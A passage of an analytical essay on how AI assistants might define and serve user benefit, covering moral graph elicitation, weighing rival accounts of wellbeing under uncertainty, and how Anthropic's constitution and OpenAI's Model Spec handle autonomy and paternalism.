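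One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold, much as grammar restricts how sentences are formed but not what people say. One possible restriction is that a value must be part of living well and not just a means to something else. Another is that a new value should improve on an older one, for instance by correcting an omission. If a user says she wants to live healthily, an assistant built this way might ask whether she cares about enjoying physical activity or about improving her test results.

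Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method developed by Klingefjord and colleagues. It works roughly as follows:

1. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. A participant may start with a verdict, for example that the Bible forbids it. The interviewer asks her to reflect on what she would pay attention to when choosing a good reply.
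3. She might say that she would look for chances for the girl to talk to trusted mentors. The method records this as a value and filters out slogans.
4. Participants judge whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation.
5. An algorithm uses the resulting network of judgements to find the values that the group considers wisest.

According to Edelman and colleagues, 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging evidence that people would accept such a procedure, but it doesn't show that the values benefit anyone, because the method stops before a model uses them to write replies. Judgements about wisdom are still a form of approval, although people give them more thought than a thumbs-up.

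The interviewer could also influence the answers, since Edelman and colleagues warn that users tend to accept what a model suggests. To test for this, researchers could have two models with different instructions interview the same people and check whether they find the same values. They could also return after a month to see whether people still endorse those values, and whether the values predict their judgements about new cases. Edelman and colleagues leave open whether values collected this way can reliably guide an assistant, and how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

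A list of values is also incomplete as a guide to benefit. The rule against mere means excludes wealth, so Dana's 4,000 euros wouldn't appear in her profile, but she may need the money for nearly everything that is in it. An assistant that knew her values perfectly would still have to predict how the letter would affect what she values.

Edelman and colleagues also address the worry about self-serving companies, suggesting that an intermediary could negotiate for thousands of users and pay an assistant's developer according to how much the assistant contributes to their flourishing, as defined by their own values. The company would then have less reason to keep people talking. But it would also have a reason to manipulate whatever measure determined its payment, so the intermediary would have to worry about bias just as a developer does.

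### Uncertainty about which account is right

Developers who can't choose between the accounts might use several at once. Suppose Dana has read the warning and still wants the fierce letter. A developer assigns a probability to each account and scores the assistant's two options under each:

| Account | Probability | Write the letter | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | 50% | 8 | 0 |
| Informed wants | 30% | 7 | 2 |
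| The good | 20% | 3 | 6 |
| Weighted total | | 6.7 | 1.8 |

Writing the letter wins easily, but adding the scores assumes that a point under one account is worth the same as a point under another. If the scores for the good were ten times larger, at 30 and 60, refusing would win by 12.6 to 12.1 with the same probabilities. None of the accounts provides a way to convert its points into another's. Adding up different people's utilities raises the same problem.

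A developer can avoid some of these comparisons by looking for actions that do well under every account. Before Dana knows about the bonus, mentioning it is such an action. Once she has read the warning, the accounts may conflict, and the best option may be one that can still be corrected. The assistant could write the letter and save it as a draft for Dana to send herself. This gives her another chance to reconsider, and she loses very little if she was right.

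This method also leaves out Dana's right to decide. Its probabilities are about what would benefit her. A developer might be certain that refusing would benefit her more and still think that the decision was hers.

### The developers' documents

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is central to training its Claude models. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new constitution*, dates its official release to 21 January 2026. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) begins with general principles, then adds more specific rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update of 18 August 2026 that covers relationships between teenagers and the assistant, false premises in users' requests, and clarity about what a model can do. Their summary of the update mentions no change to the general principles.

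Neither company commits itself to one account of benefit:

| Document | What the developer wants | Nearest account |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | attention to a user's immediate desires and deeper goals | wants |
| Constitution | weight for her long-term flourishing | the good |
| Constitution | only the kinds of reliance she would endorse on reflection | informed wants |
| Constitution | people who leave a conversation feeling better off | the good, in a hedonist version |
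| Model Spec | as much autonomy for users as is safe and feasible | wants, or a right to decide |
| Model Spec | as little harm as possible | depends on what counts as harm |

Anthropic also appeals to humanity's "accumulated wisdom" about how to be good for someone. It counts flattery and encouraging isolation as corrosive, paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of real care. This resembles an objective list of what is good for people, though it mostly describes how to treat them rather than what makes their lives go well.

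OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, says that models should help users make their own best decisions. Models should avoid steering people with an agenda, but should clarify assumptions and give critical feedback where appropriate. This is close to the informed wants account, with the user doing the final reasoning herself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* also lists respect for users' freedom as one of the spec's purposes.

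Both companies' texts seem to support reply B for Dana. In Anthropic's example, a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude may voice its concerns, but should then try to fix the bug as the user wishes. By analogy, it should warn Dana about the bonus and, if she insists, write the fierce letter. OpenAI's emphasis on autonomy and critical feedback seems to support the same reply.

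The difference is clearer for a user who talks to an assistant every evening instead of seeing friends, and says she likes it that way. Anthropic wants Claude to provide emotional support while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support, and to avoid encouraging dependence that isn't in her genuine interest. OpenAI's first principle, taken alone, favours letting her use the tool as she chooses, so any reason to intervene would have to come from the principle about harm or from a more specific rule. If she is getting lonelier without minding, Anthropic's text gives the assistant a more direct reason to raise the subject, but also more room to be wrong about her.

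Anthropic's standard for reliance is ambiguous in such a case. If she would endorse her evenings with the assistant even after careful thought, her reliance is acceptable by the test of reflection. But it may still be bad for her if her "genuine interest" includes friendship whether or not she wants it. Anthropic asks Claude to give flourishing "appropriate weight" without being paternalistic, but doesn't say how much weight is appropriate.

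Edelman and colleagues would expect this problem, since they class the Model Spec and constitutions for AI among the text-based approaches they criticise. Anthropic partly answers their criticism by explaining its reasons at length in its document, which gives a model more guidance than an instruction to be helpful. Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, though it accepts that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. It also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. To find out how either company's models treat someone who has read the warning and still wants the fierce letter, an outside researcher would have to make that request many times and count each kind of reply.
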